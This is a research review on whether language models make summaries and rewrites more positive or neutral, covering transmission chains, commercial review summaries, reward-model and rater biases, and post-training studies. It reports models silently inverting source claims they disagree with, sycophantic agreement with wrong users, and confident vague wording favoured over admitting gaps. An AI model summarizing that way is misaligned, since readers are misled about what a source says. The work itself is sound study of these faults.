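If the slope s lies between −1 and 1, running the chain repeatedly brings every text toward the same value, called the attractor. A text that starts at this value also ends there, so the attractor equals I/(1 − s), where I is the intercept. Each run multiplies a text's distance from the attractor by s, and the attractor's strength is defined as 1 − s.

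A line through the five emotions has a slope of about 0.68 and an attractor at about 6.2, well into the positive range. The paper's alternative figures for disgust and anxiety move the attractor only to 6.4. The posts in the companion study started at 5.6 on average, so a pull toward 6.2 should have made them slightly more positive, but they fell to about 4.2. A line fitted to five posts is crude, but no single attractor seems to fit both studies.

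The instruction to share "the important parts" may be responsible, though nobody has tested this explanation. In a post that is all joy, the joy is arguably the point, while in a mixed announcement the model can treat feelings as secondary to the facts. Several of the companion posts also mixed emotions, including one whose author was both "thrilled" and "terrified". The summary of that post was slightly negative, perhaps because it kept more of the fear than the excitement.

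Perez and colleagues ran their own chains on six older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. The chains started from 20 human-written texts and ran for 50 steps. When the models were asked to rephrase without changing the meaning, the distribution of positive and negative texts changed little. Toxicity, measured as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language, quickly fell to near zero. The models therefore sanitized the texts without making them more cheerful, which fits a tendency to avoid conflict better than a tendency to spread good news.

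More freedom made the texts more positive. The attractor for positivity was significantly higher when models were told to take inspiration from a text or continue it than when they were told to rephrase it. The first two tasks require new material, so the result suggests that confabulations may also lean positive. But a made-up continuation of a story is not a false statement, and a model may reasonably continue a sad story with a happier scene.

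An earlier chain experiment by Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) found a human-like negativity bias in a GPT-3 model. As Perez and colleagues describe it, the model often favoured negative over positive information, both in what it preserved and in what it generated. So not all language models have had a positive lean. The result is weaker evidence about current systems, which have had several more generations of training.

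### The last step, for a human reader

In 100 steps between AI agents, the valence of the anxious posts rose by about one point. It then rose from 2.55 to 5.14 in a single step, when Gemini shared the message with a human reader. The share that read mainly as anxious fell from 96% to 27%, and 55% now read as hopeful. Anger also fell, from 94% to 59%, while joy did not change.

Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that mentioning a human reader activates the model's training to be helpful, and that the model in effect equates being helpful with being positive. The instruction didn't say what the reader hoped to hear, so the effect looks more like a general preference for pleasant content than agreement with a particular person. It is the study's best evidence for the pleasing view.

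This is not a clean test, though, because the final instruction both mentioned a human and stopped asking for only the important parts. Ghafouri and Ferrara also applied it only to messages that had already passed through 100 copies of the model. Giving the original anxious post straight to a model with the same instruction would show whether one rewrite is enough. If it is, ordinary users could see the effect every day. The last step changed very little in the studies of facts, certainty and argument, so something about emotional material seems to matter.

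### Facts, confidence and disagreement

The same paper tracked other properties, and most of them moved toward the middle or disappeared. In the study of facts, Gemini passed along a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. The article shrank to around 50 words and kept about nine of the 26 details the researchers had marked, with most of the loss happening within 20 steps. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the model deleted information rather than replacing it with generic content.

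The deletions had no obvious bias toward good news. The councilman who opposed the plan almost disappeared, but so did the 35 jobs that it was expected to create. Quotations and cautious phrases were also lost early, some within a single step. Omitting a cautious phrase can bring a summary closer to a false claim. If an opponent says that costs are "likely to increase" and the summary reports that they will, it has added certainty that wasn't in the source.

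To study confidence, the researchers wrote ten short texts that gave the same facts about artificial sweeteners and weight, in wording that ranged from very tentative to claims of "mathematical fact". On a confidence scale from 0 to 10, the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2, and nearly all converged on about 4.4. The gap between the most and least confident fell from 4.81 to 0.60. The scores moved toward the middle from both ends, which fits the view that summaries drift toward the neutral.

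Ghafouri and Ferrara also noticed that the most assertive texts lost an average of 2.27 points of confidence, while the most tentative gained only 1.70. They take this as a sign that the model penalizes overclaiming more than hedging. But the most assertive texts started 2.8 points from 4.4 and the most tentative only 2.0, so an equally strong pull toward 4.4 from both directions would produce a similar difference. Moderate wording isn't always safer, either, because a confidence of 4.4 is too high for a claim with very weak evidence.

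Disagreement fared worse. A text about data privacy presented three perspectives, attributed each to people who held it, and explained that every approach had drawbacks. After 100 steps, fewer than one of the three perspectives remained on average, and only 59% of the texts still acknowledged a trade-off. The model replaced the lost material with frameworks, pillars and numbered lists that were not in the source. It seldom took a side, but it presented an argument between people as a problem of organization.

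Yet in debates about new housing and about a controversial speaker at a university, Gemini kept more of the strong arguments than the weak ones, whichever side they supported. It kept 19% of the key content of supporting arguments and 20% of that of opposing ones. In the speaker debate, it kept the risk of violence about as well as the principle of free speech, so it wasn't deleting everything unpleasant.

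### What the readers noticed

Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each of the five kinds of text. Some read the original and others read the version from the final step. For the library article, those who read the original answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for those who read the processed version. Only 1% of the second group could identify the councilman who had objected. That group rated the text as less informative, but their support for the project did not differ significantly from the first group's.

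The processing made the sweetener texts more credible to readers, raising ratings from 3.78 to 4.42 out of 7 for the tentative text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for the assertive one. Readers also thought the new level of confidence was more appropriate, although the evidence had not changed. The processing didn't make them more willing to use sweeteners.

They were better at spotting lost balance and lost feeling. For the speaker debate, agreement that the text treated both sides fairly fell from 6.46 to 4.46. For the more emotional of two personal posts, ratings of how genuine it felt fell from 6.02 to 4.74. People may therefore notice that a sanitized text is bland but be unable to recover the objection or warning it left out. These texts had been rewritten 101 times, so we can infer little from them about the size of the effects in an ordinary summary.

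### One summary at a time

Most people read summaries made directly from the source. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize 1,000 news interviews from CNN and NPR and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The paper lists how often each label changed to each of the others, and adding up those changes gives the direction of the drift.

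| Model | Sources | Moved up | Moved down | Moved to neutral | Moved away from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | News | 14.2% | 10.6% | 13.1% | 11.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | News | 11.6% | 10.3% | 11.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | News | 12.0% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | News | 16.4% | 9.8% | 15.5% | 9.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Reviews | 7.9% | 8.1% | 11.3% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Reviews | 6.5% | 8.0% | 9.5% | 2.9% |
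| Llama-3.2-3B | Reviews | 7.6% | 7.3% | 9.9% | 2.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | Reviews | 10.7% | 23.8% | 28.1% | 2.4% |

On news, all four models moved slightly more summaries up than down. For GPT-3.5-turbo the difference is 36 summaries in 1,000, which would arise by chance about one time in fifty. For the two Llama models the difference could easily be chance. On reviews, all four models moved summaries into neutral, but there was no general upward drift. Phi-3-mini moved more than twice as many down as up.

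Some of the changes may be labelling errors. If GPT-4o-mini mislabelled sources and summaries at random and equally often, changes in opposite directions would roughly balance. They nearly do on the news interviews, where GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries went from negative to neutral in 11.2% of cases and from neutral to negative in 8.6%. On reviews, GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries moved into neutral more than three times as often as they moved out of it, so random mislabelling is a poor explanation.

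The raw percentages can still be misleading because they depend on how many sources started in each category. GPT-3.5-turbo moved 7.4% of all the reviews from positive to neutral and 3.9% from negative to neutral. Alessa and colleagues infer from figures like these that the models play down praise. But if 80% of the reviews were positive and 10% negative, the model would have neutralized about 9% of the positive reviews and 39% of the negative ones, softening criticism at about four times the rate of praise. Regardless of the starting mix, the share of positive labels fell by 3.6 percentage points from the reviews to their summaries, and the share of negative labels fell by 4.6 points.

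A summary can change a review's sentiment label without inventing any facts. In one example, a customer enjoyed a Samsung tablet's apps, speed and custom pages but returned it because it had too little storage. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral. The summary mentioned the customization and apps but left out the speed and the customer's remark about still enjoying the tablet most of the time. It also listed the faults, so its label was negative. Everything in the summary came from the review. One peer reviewer objected that a single label oversimplifies texts that mix praise and criticism, as this one does.

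Alessa and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to be an unbiased summarizer and not to alter the sentiment, but this had little effect. The share of changed labels fell from 21.9% to 21.0% on news and rose from 14.5% to 15.2% on reviews.

All four of those models are now outdated. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, reports that the sentiment changed in 26.42% of cases, up from 21.86% in the first version. The whole increase comes from two newer models. In their replies to reviewers, Alessa and colleagues gave rates of 41.9% on news and 26.5% on reviews for Gemma-3-27B, and 45.9% and 27.8% for Qwen3-4B. Averaging these with the older results gives exactly 26.42%. The newer models therefore changed the sentiment more often, but the rates count changes in either direction, so they don't show whether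 the summaries lean one way.

### The purchase experiment

Press coverage presented this work as evidence of a positive slant. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summaries introduced a positive framing. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reported the same result.

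Among the experiment's 70 participants, those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. But the researchers deliberately picked examples in which the framing changed a lot, such as from negative to positive. In the first version's table, the framing changed from negative to positive in only 1.4% to 2.2% of the review summaries, depending on the model.

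The experiment is good evidence that a large shift in tone affects what people say they would buy. It can't establish that summaries usually shift that way, because the choice of examples determined the direction in advance. The study's 60% hallucination rate, which Live Science connected to questions about the products, came from a separate test in which models judged whether news items were true, so it doesn't measure invented praise in reviews.

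### Summaries on commercial sites

The evidence for a positive lean is stronger in summaries that companies publish. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries for 905 US hotels with 96,630 customer reviews. It scored both with VADER, a program that rates sentiment from −1 to +1 by adding up the emotional values of the words. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was largest for hotels with middling to poor ratings and shrank toward zero for those with five stars.

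That gap could exist even if the summaries were fair. Suppose 88% of a hotel's reviews score 0.95 and the other 12% score −0.95. The average is 0.72, but a summary that accurately described the typical review would score 0.95. The scoring formula could also produce a gap. VADER converts the total x of the word values into x/√(x² + 15), which flattens out as x grows. A review with a total of 4 scores 0.72, while a summary with the same tone but three times as many emotional words has a total of 12 and scores 0.95.

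The gap was larger for hotels with fewer reviews, even after Quan and Shen took the hotel's rating into account. This finding is harder to attribute to the measurement. They suggest that the model defaults to being positive when it has little information. The pleasing view predicts the same for a poorly scanned staff review. Still, the finding is a correlation, and TripAdvisor may have instructed its model to emphasize what guests enjoyed.

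A summary can also be positive because its sources are. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* found that Amazon sellers who manipulate their reviews receive more positive AI summaries than other sellers, even when their average ratings are similar. When a summary accurately repeats a fake review, its false claims about the product come from the person who faked the review.

On Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, AI summaries of users' posts lean positive for two reasons. The system samples more of the positive posts, and its summaries are more positive than the posts it sampled. Only the second reason involves the wording of the summary, and a reader who sees only the summary can't tell how much each contributed. The summaries alone did not have a significant effect on public sentiment there, in contrast to the purchase experiment, which used hand-picked examples.

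### Editing essays and medical answers

Rewriting doesn't always make a text calmer. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model to revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The students had written the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT, and had also revised them by hand, so the researchers could compare their edits with the models'. The AI edits roughly doubled both positive and negative wording. Neither a positive lean nor a pull toward neutral would produce both increases. An argumentative essay is supposed to persuade, so the models may have been following the genre, which would fit the context view.

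An essay's position is separate from its tone. In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. With extensive use of the model, nearly 70% more essays took no side. However, the researchers randomized only who had access. Participants chose how much to use the model, and those without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write.

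Abdulhai and colleagues also examined peer reviews for a 2026 machine learning conference, about a fifth of which were AI-generated. Those reviews gave scores one point higher on average than the others. But reviewers who use AI to write their reviews may differ from their colleagues in other ways, including how carefully they read the paper, so the higher scores are not clear evidence that AI makes reviews more positive.

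*Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026) compared medical answers from several models with answers by physicians, and the direction of drift depended on the task. When the models answered questions themselves, a sentiment classifier rated 43% to 45% of their answers as very negative, against 37% of the physicians' answers. The difference is only three or four answers in a set of about 50 questions, but it isn't evidence of sugar-coating. When the models rephrased a physician's answer, the result was less emotionally extreme than the original.

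Patients preferred the rephrased answers for their clarity and tone, and the answers stayed close in meaning to the originals, with similarity scores of up to 0.93 out of 1. But Barone and colleagues note that this measure can miss a wrong dose or an omitted detail. A gentler answer may be what a frightened patient needs, provided it still contains the warning, which a tone score can't establish.

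### Which of these changes were inventions

None of these studies isolates the unsupported statements and measures their tone. Ravichander and colleagues isolated such statements in news summaries but didn't rate their tone.

A few of the examples contain individual inventions. In one, a student had written that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which no longer followed, and added that the country should wait until it could "truly reap their advantages". The edit reversed the student's opinion of the cars, making it positive. Abdulhai and colleagues chose the example to illustrate how edits change meaning, so it can't show how often such reversals are favourable.

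For whole texts, the evidence is clearest for harsh material. When models repeatedly rewrite a text, abuse, disgust and very strong emotion tend to fade, while anger and practical objections can last much longer. Favourable material is less predictable: joy survived 100 steps almost intact, mildly cheerful posts became emotionally flat, and product reviews lost both praise and criticism. A uniform positive lean should not produce this mix of results, so sanitizing fits better. The one experiment that ended with a human reader also showed an extra shift toward the positive.

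Several faults could produce the same scores. RLHF might reduce a model's emotional range, or a model might override a source that conflicts with its training, and either could make the text milder. Only separate ratings of the supported and unsupported claims could show whether the invented claims lean positive or neutral. The hotel data suggest starting with summaries of sources that contain very little information.

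## Does preference training cause the drift?

Most experiments on summaries test finished models, so they can show that a text became milder but not which stage of training caused the change. Many people suspect preference training. If they are right, the reward signal should favour mild or pleasant text, and training on it should make models write more that way. Researchers have examined both predictions, but seldom in the same study.

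### What reward models score highly

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten open reward models to score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Because the answer is so short, they could test every token in each model's vocabulary, about 128,000 for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. They then compared the scores with two lists in which experts had rated the emotional value of words.

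When Christian and colleagues asked for something great, the reward models scored positive words higher than negative ones. In eight of the ten models, the score also rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative words. But "love" is a better answer than "murder" to a request for something great, and when they asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher. So the reward models were largely scoring how well a word fitted the question, which is closer to the context view than to the pleasing view.

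Other results from the same experiment fit the middle view. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After allowing for sentiment, this was statistically clear in eight models for the "worst" question, five for "greatest" and two for "best". A preference for common words resembles the typicality bias that could make models' writing less varied. A few answers, including the noncommittal "depends" and "impossible", also scored well as both the best and the worst thing.

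One Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, but several models also gave low scores to ordinary words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear too often in the rejected answers used in harmlessness training. A model trained on these scores would learn to avoid certain subjects, which is different from learning to be cheerful about them.

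*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested full answers, which can be vague or flattering in ways that single words can't. It used pairs of answers in which a language model had rewritten one to exaggerate a single feature, such as vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored the same pairs. For vagueness, the reward models' scores conflicted with the human majority's choice more than half the time, usually because the vague answer scored higher. In one of the paper's examples, the specific answer says that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while the vague one says that it supports health and enhances well-being. One suggested reason is that raters have difficulty finding errors in vague statements, so training data seldom penalize vagueness.

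The same reward models chose the sycophantic answer about as often as the human judges did, or slightly less. But the language models that the researchers used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Developers who replace human raters with such judges could therefore add a bias toward agreement that the humans didn't have.

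Newer reward models still have some of these faults. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on questions with known answers. They kept only the questions that a reward model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. Depending on the model, the wrong answer then scored above the correct one 24% to 63% of the time. They also put the words "I'm not entirely sure" in front of some answers. All five models scored wrong answers higher without this hedge than with it, and adding it to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

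A reward model can favour vague answers and also penalise hedged ones, because a sentence can be vague and confident at once. If the middle of a staff review is missing, a model could admit "I could not read pages two and three", or it could write "She contributes across a range of areas", which is confident and almost impossible to disprove. A reward model with both biases would favour the second sentence, even if it gave no credit for making the employee look good. None of these studies tested unreadable documents, though, so this is an inference from how the models score other answers.

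### What people choose

A reward model's bias can come from the people whose choices it learned to predict. The best-known early evidence is from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The paper described pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset with 23 features, then used a statistical model to work out which features predicted the human choice. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. People also favored truthful answers, which later accounts of the study often leave out.

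The newest check suggests that the preference for agreement is real but small. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (October 2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, scored answers from three preference datasets on a scale from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly endorses what the user said). Ties were the most common result. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects choices from five countries. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third.

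Agreement isn't always a fault, because an accurate answer agrees with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore separated the pairs by whether the user's claim was valid, and found that many of the clearest preferences for agreement were in cases where agreement was appropriate. But raters sometimes preferred agreement even when the claim was invalid. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Who the raters are and how they understand their task may matter more than any general human liking for flattery.

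All of this concerns agreement with a user, but an answer can be cheerful without agreeing with anyone. Oprea and Bâra (2026) examined tone directly in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, again using HH-RLHF. Raters' choices had almost no correlation with how positive an answer was (about 0.017) or how polite it was (about −0.007).

The comparison may understate the effect of tone, but only slightly. Two answers to a question about grief will both sound sad, so much of the variation in sentiment comes from the subject, and raters only compare answers to the same question. Even if nine-tenths of the variation came from the question, a correlation of 0.017 would mean that raters chose the more positive of two answers roughly 53% of the time.

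Oprea and Bâra trained a model to tell chosen from rejected answers and gave it one extra measurement at a time. Adding toxicity raised its score from 0.74 to 0.80, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was the largest gain from any single measurement. Extremely toxic answers were also more common among the rejected ones. Raters seem to punish abuse without rewarding cheerfulness much, which would explain why toxicity disappeared so quickly in the transmission chains of Perez and colleagues while the balance of positive and negative texts hardly changed.

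A weak preference can still have a large effect once a developer optimizes for it. In the standard formula, a 53% chance of being chosen corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.12. At the optimum of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/β), which is about 3.3 when β is 0.1. If praise and criticism were equally likely for an unreadable page before training, praise would rise from 50% to about 77%. This calculation assumes that the reward model learns the gap exactly, that the two answers don't differ in any other way, and that training reaches the optimum, which it rarely does. The weak correlations therefore don't rule out preference training as a cause, though they make it less plausible that developers are simply passing on a strong human preference for good news.

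Many developers now have a language model, rather than human raters, grade answers against a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of rubrics that stress admirable values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They trained copies of a small Llama model for 1,000 steps, some with rubrics that emphasized a value and others with rubrics that played it down. Emphasizing the values raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points. However, they had selected 20 values that were likely to have this effect, and values picked at random moved the rate in both directions. The experiment shows that stressing such values in a rubric can make a model more agreeable, but it doesn't establish that most rubrics have this effect.

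### Values that were there before the raters

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model further on human choices, so some of its biases may predate that training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models built on Llama tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma tended to give higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The word probabilities of the two pretrained models already showed the same difference.

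To rule out other explanations, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference was largest at the start of training, then narrowed and stabilized without closing. With another dataset, removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

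This matters for the question of cause, though it isn't evidence of a lean toward good news, since freedom and love are both pleasant. If a model becomes more cheerful during preference training, the reward model may be the cause, but the reward model's own preference for cheerfulness may come from pretraining rather than from raters. Comparing a language model before and after preference training shows when a lean appears in its answers, but finding where the lean originated requires further experiments.

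### The same document with one claim changed

The most detailed comparison of training stages concerns a different kind of error. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair differed only in one central claim, presented as the conclusion of a large multi-institution study. In one version the claim agreed with what language models generally treat as true or acceptable, and in the other it conflicted. The researchers asked models to summarize each document, and a separate model classified how each summary treated the claim.

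A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. The other categories included weakening the claim ("confirmed" becoming "alleges"), refusing to summarize, and "silent inversion", the paper's term for stating the opposite of the source without any sign of the change. The main measure was the percentage of faithful summaries for claims the model accepted minus the percentage for claims it rejected. A model that summarized accepted and rejected claims equally faithfully would score zero.

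All 22 checkpoints (saved versions of models at various stages of training) had a positive gap, ranging from 3.8 points to 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Larger models tended to have larger gaps. Llama 3.1's was 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 with 70 billion. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on documents they agreed with, so a general inability to summarize can't explain the gap.

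For some open models, Zahraei and colleagues could test versions saved after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO. The gap grew from 4.2 to 31.2 points for Tulu-3 70B, from 6.3 to 26.1 for Tulu-3 8B, and from 5.0 to 11.3 for OLMo-3 7B. The errors of Tulu-3 70B also became harder to notice. On documents about safety topics, which include health misinformation and social bias, its share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, while silent inversions rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Hedged summaries, which would at least have alerted a reader, rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

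DPO appears responsible for almost all of the gap in these figures, but the split was more even in a controlled rerun, for which Zahraei and colleagues trained a Llama model themselves with the Tulu-3 data and method. Supervised fine-tuning produced a gap of 9.7 points and DPO added another 12.1, so by this measure more than two-fifths of the gap was present before preference training began. They conclude that post-training as a whole creates the gap and that DPO contributes the most to it.

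They also removed the safety data from both stages. Faithfulness after DPO improved by 7.5 points on safety topics, but the overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2. The models became slightly less faithful on mathematics and ordinary facts. Safety training therefore explains some of the rewriting of sensitive documents, but much of the rest seems to come from models substituting prior knowledge for the document's content.

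Their best causal evidence came from a further experiment in which they rebuilt the training pairs to favor faithful summaries of disagreeable documents, then repeated only the DPO stage. The gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7. What developers reward clearly affects how honestly a model reports a source it disagrees with. The experiment doesn't show that DPO as a method is the cause, because RLHF might have had the same effect with the same preferences, and nobody has yet trained matched models with both methods to compare them.

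When Zahraei and colleagues scored the documents with Tulu-3's reward model, the faithful summary scored higher in 97.4% of pairs on subjective topics and 78.6% on safety topics. On average, the reward signal therefore encouraged faithful summaries, though less strongly on safety topics.

### A lean toward what the model holds true

These results do not prove that preference training sanitizes, although some of the changes do make a text more comfortable. If a document reports that a common vaccine causes brain damage, a summary that silently reverses the claim is both more reassuring and closer to the truth. But reversing a document's claim that smoking is harmless gives the reader worse news than the source did. In both cases the error moves toward what the model treats as correct, and whether the result is pleasant depends on which falsehood the document contained.

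The results on subjective topics support this interpretation. The documents on politics, moral judgments about history and unsettled science produced almost no gap, which Zahraei and colleagues attribute to the lack of any confident belief for the document to contradict. Under the pleasing view, the lean should be greatest where the model lacks knowledge and has gaps to fill. That is nearly the opposite of a mechanism that rewrites sources when the model is confident.

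A model has no prior belief about whether a particular employee misses deadlines, so a tendency to enforce its beliefs is unlikely to make it soften that complaint in a staff review. The model might still soften a remark that breaks a social norm, such as an insult about the employee's nationality. The tendency would not apply to the two unreadable pages, because they contain no claim to reject.

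Zahraei and colleagues study the suppression or alteration of source content, which they distinguish from hallucination, defined as making up content that is absent from the source. A summary that reports the opposite of a study's conclusion is still a confabulation in the broad sense, because it makes a false statement about the study, whereas a hedge or a refusal does not. Their measurement follows one claim from source to summary, so changes in the rest of the text can't produce the result, as they can with the tone scores used in most work on summaries. It doesn't detect unrelated details that the summary may have invented.

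Silent inversion may also be rarer outside the experiment. Seven models summarized 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, both directly and after reasoning first. They were unfaithful in 37% to 46% of the direct summaries, but only two of all 4,592 responses silently reversed a claim. Most of the unfaithful responses weakened the claim instead. Zahraei and colleagues think models correct casual posts more mildly because the posts assert their claims less forcefully than an institutional report does.

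### Does the KL penalty flatten emotion?

If preference training does make text more neutral, one proposed cause is the KL penalty, the part of RLHF that holds a model close to its starting point. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (August 2026), Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues call it the primary driver of neutrality. They reported training Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, with penalties of different strengths. They measured sentiment variance, which is how widely the summaries vary in emotional tone, and ROUGE-L, a score for how much of a reference summary's wording the model's summary shares.

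| Training | β | ROUGE-L | Sentiment variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | 35.8 | 0.210 |
| RLHF | 0.05 | 36.2 | 0.184 |
| RLHF | 0.10 | 36.8 | 0.121 |
| RLHF | 0.20 | 37.1 | 0.073 |
| DPO | 0.10 | 36.1 | 0.168 |
| DPO | 0.20 | 36.4 | 0.152 |
| DPO | 0.50 | 36.7 | 0.141 |

Variance fell as β rose, and Krasitskii and colleagues infer that the penalty suppresses emotion. But the penalty should do the reverse. Training started from the fine-tuned model, which had a variance of 0.210, and a very strong penalty would keep the model from changing at all. Strengthening the penalty should therefore bring the variance back toward 0.210, but the reported figures move steadily away from it.

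To see how large the discrepancy is, suppose the reward model gives neutral wording a bonus of 0.1. At the optimum, RLHF multiplies the odds of neutral wording by exp(0.1/β), which is about 7.4 when β is 0.05, 2.7 when it is 0.1 and 1.6 when it is 0.2. The flattening should therefore be worst when the penalty β is weakest. If the reward favoured emotional wording instead, variance would start above 0.210 and fall toward it as β rose, but that would not explain a further drop to 0.073.

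The ROUGE-L scores have the same problem, moving further from the fine-tuned model's as β rises in both RLHF and DPO. Everything in the table looks as if a higher β had let the models change more. Krasitskii and colleagues' code may not have matched their equations, in which a higher β means a stronger penalty. Some researchers, including Christian, Thompson and colleagues, write the formula so that a higher β means a weaker one. If the code used that convention, the results would be unremarkable, since the summaries would have become flatter as the models followed the reward more freely. This is speculation, and rerunning the code would settle it.

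Their second argument is that the KL penalty accounts for about 82% of the "negative attribution" on emotional words. The researchers divided the influence of each part of the training objective into a share that encouraged emotional words and a share that discouraged them. The 82% is the discouraging share of the KL penalty's own influence, not the penalty's share of all the suppression. The discouraging share was 58% for the reward model and 75% for clipping, which limits how far a single update can change the model. The three discouraging shares add up to 215%, so they can't be portions of one total.

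The penalty's share of all the suppression can't be calculated from the table, which gives only the split within each part and not how strong each part was overall. If all three parts were equally strong, the penalty's share would be 82 out of 215, or 38%. If the penalty were a tenth as strong as each of the others, its share would be about 6%.

The penalty is also unlikely to be the original cause because it has no effect until something else has changed the model. At the first step of training, the model and its reference copy are identical, so the KL term is zero. It discourages emotional words only if training has made them more common.

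To defend their account, Krasitskii and colleagues relaxed the penalty only for emotional words. Variance rose from 0.121 to 0.158 with a moderate relaxation and to 0.167 with a larger one. This fits their claim but conflicts with the equations as much as the main result does. Relaxing the penalty gives the reward more influence over those words, so if the reward had flattened them, they should have become even flatter. A reversed β would explain this result too.

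All six versions with preference training produced summaries whose sentiment varied less than the fine-tuned model's, by between 12% and 65%. That could mean the summaries all became equally cheerful, but in a small check with 50 pairs of summaries, three human raters found the ones written after RLHF more neutral. The most likely cause is the reward, perhaps because it favors familiar wording. These scores are for whole summaries, so they don't measure the sentiment of invented statements separately.

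### Inventions without preference training

One way to test the causal claim is to look at a system that makes things up but has had no preference training. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, is a good candidate. According to *Calm-Whisper* (2025), it was trained on 680,000 hours of speech data. Like a chatbot, it generates text one token at a time, and it can produce fluent sentences that nobody said.

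In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper in the spring of 2023. The speakers, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder, were mostly telling familiar stories, describing pictures or talking about their lives. Whisper added invented text to 187 of the recordings (1.4%). It did this more often for people whose speech contained long pauses, so silence in the audio is much like an unreadable page in a document.

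Some of Whisper's inventions were horrible rather than agreeable or sanitized. After a speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, Whisper added that "he killed a number of people". After a sentence about firefighters rescuing a father and a cat, it added a blood-soaked stroller. Unlike most research on language models, the study examined the fabricated text separately from the accurate text around it.

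Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the inventions as harmful, judging them by the damage they could do rather than by how positive they were. Besides violence, the harmful group includes invented names, relationships and illnesses, a category that can include pleasant inventions. It also includes false authority, which covers web addresses and the phrase "Thank you for watching!", added to a story about Cinderella dancing with the prince. The 38% is therefore not the share of inventions that were dark, and it can't be compared with a valence score.

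Their method of finding inventions probably affected the mix as well. They ran the recordings through Whisper twice, a few weeks apart, and looked for passages that came out differently. This catches inventions that vary between runs, but it would have missed any stock phrase that Whisper repeated word for word. Later work suggests that there are many such phrases. Barański and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, gave Whisper recordings without speech and collected the outputs that kept recurring. According to the summary of their results in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), a newer version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of these recordings, often acknowledgments, fillers and phrases typical of subtitles.

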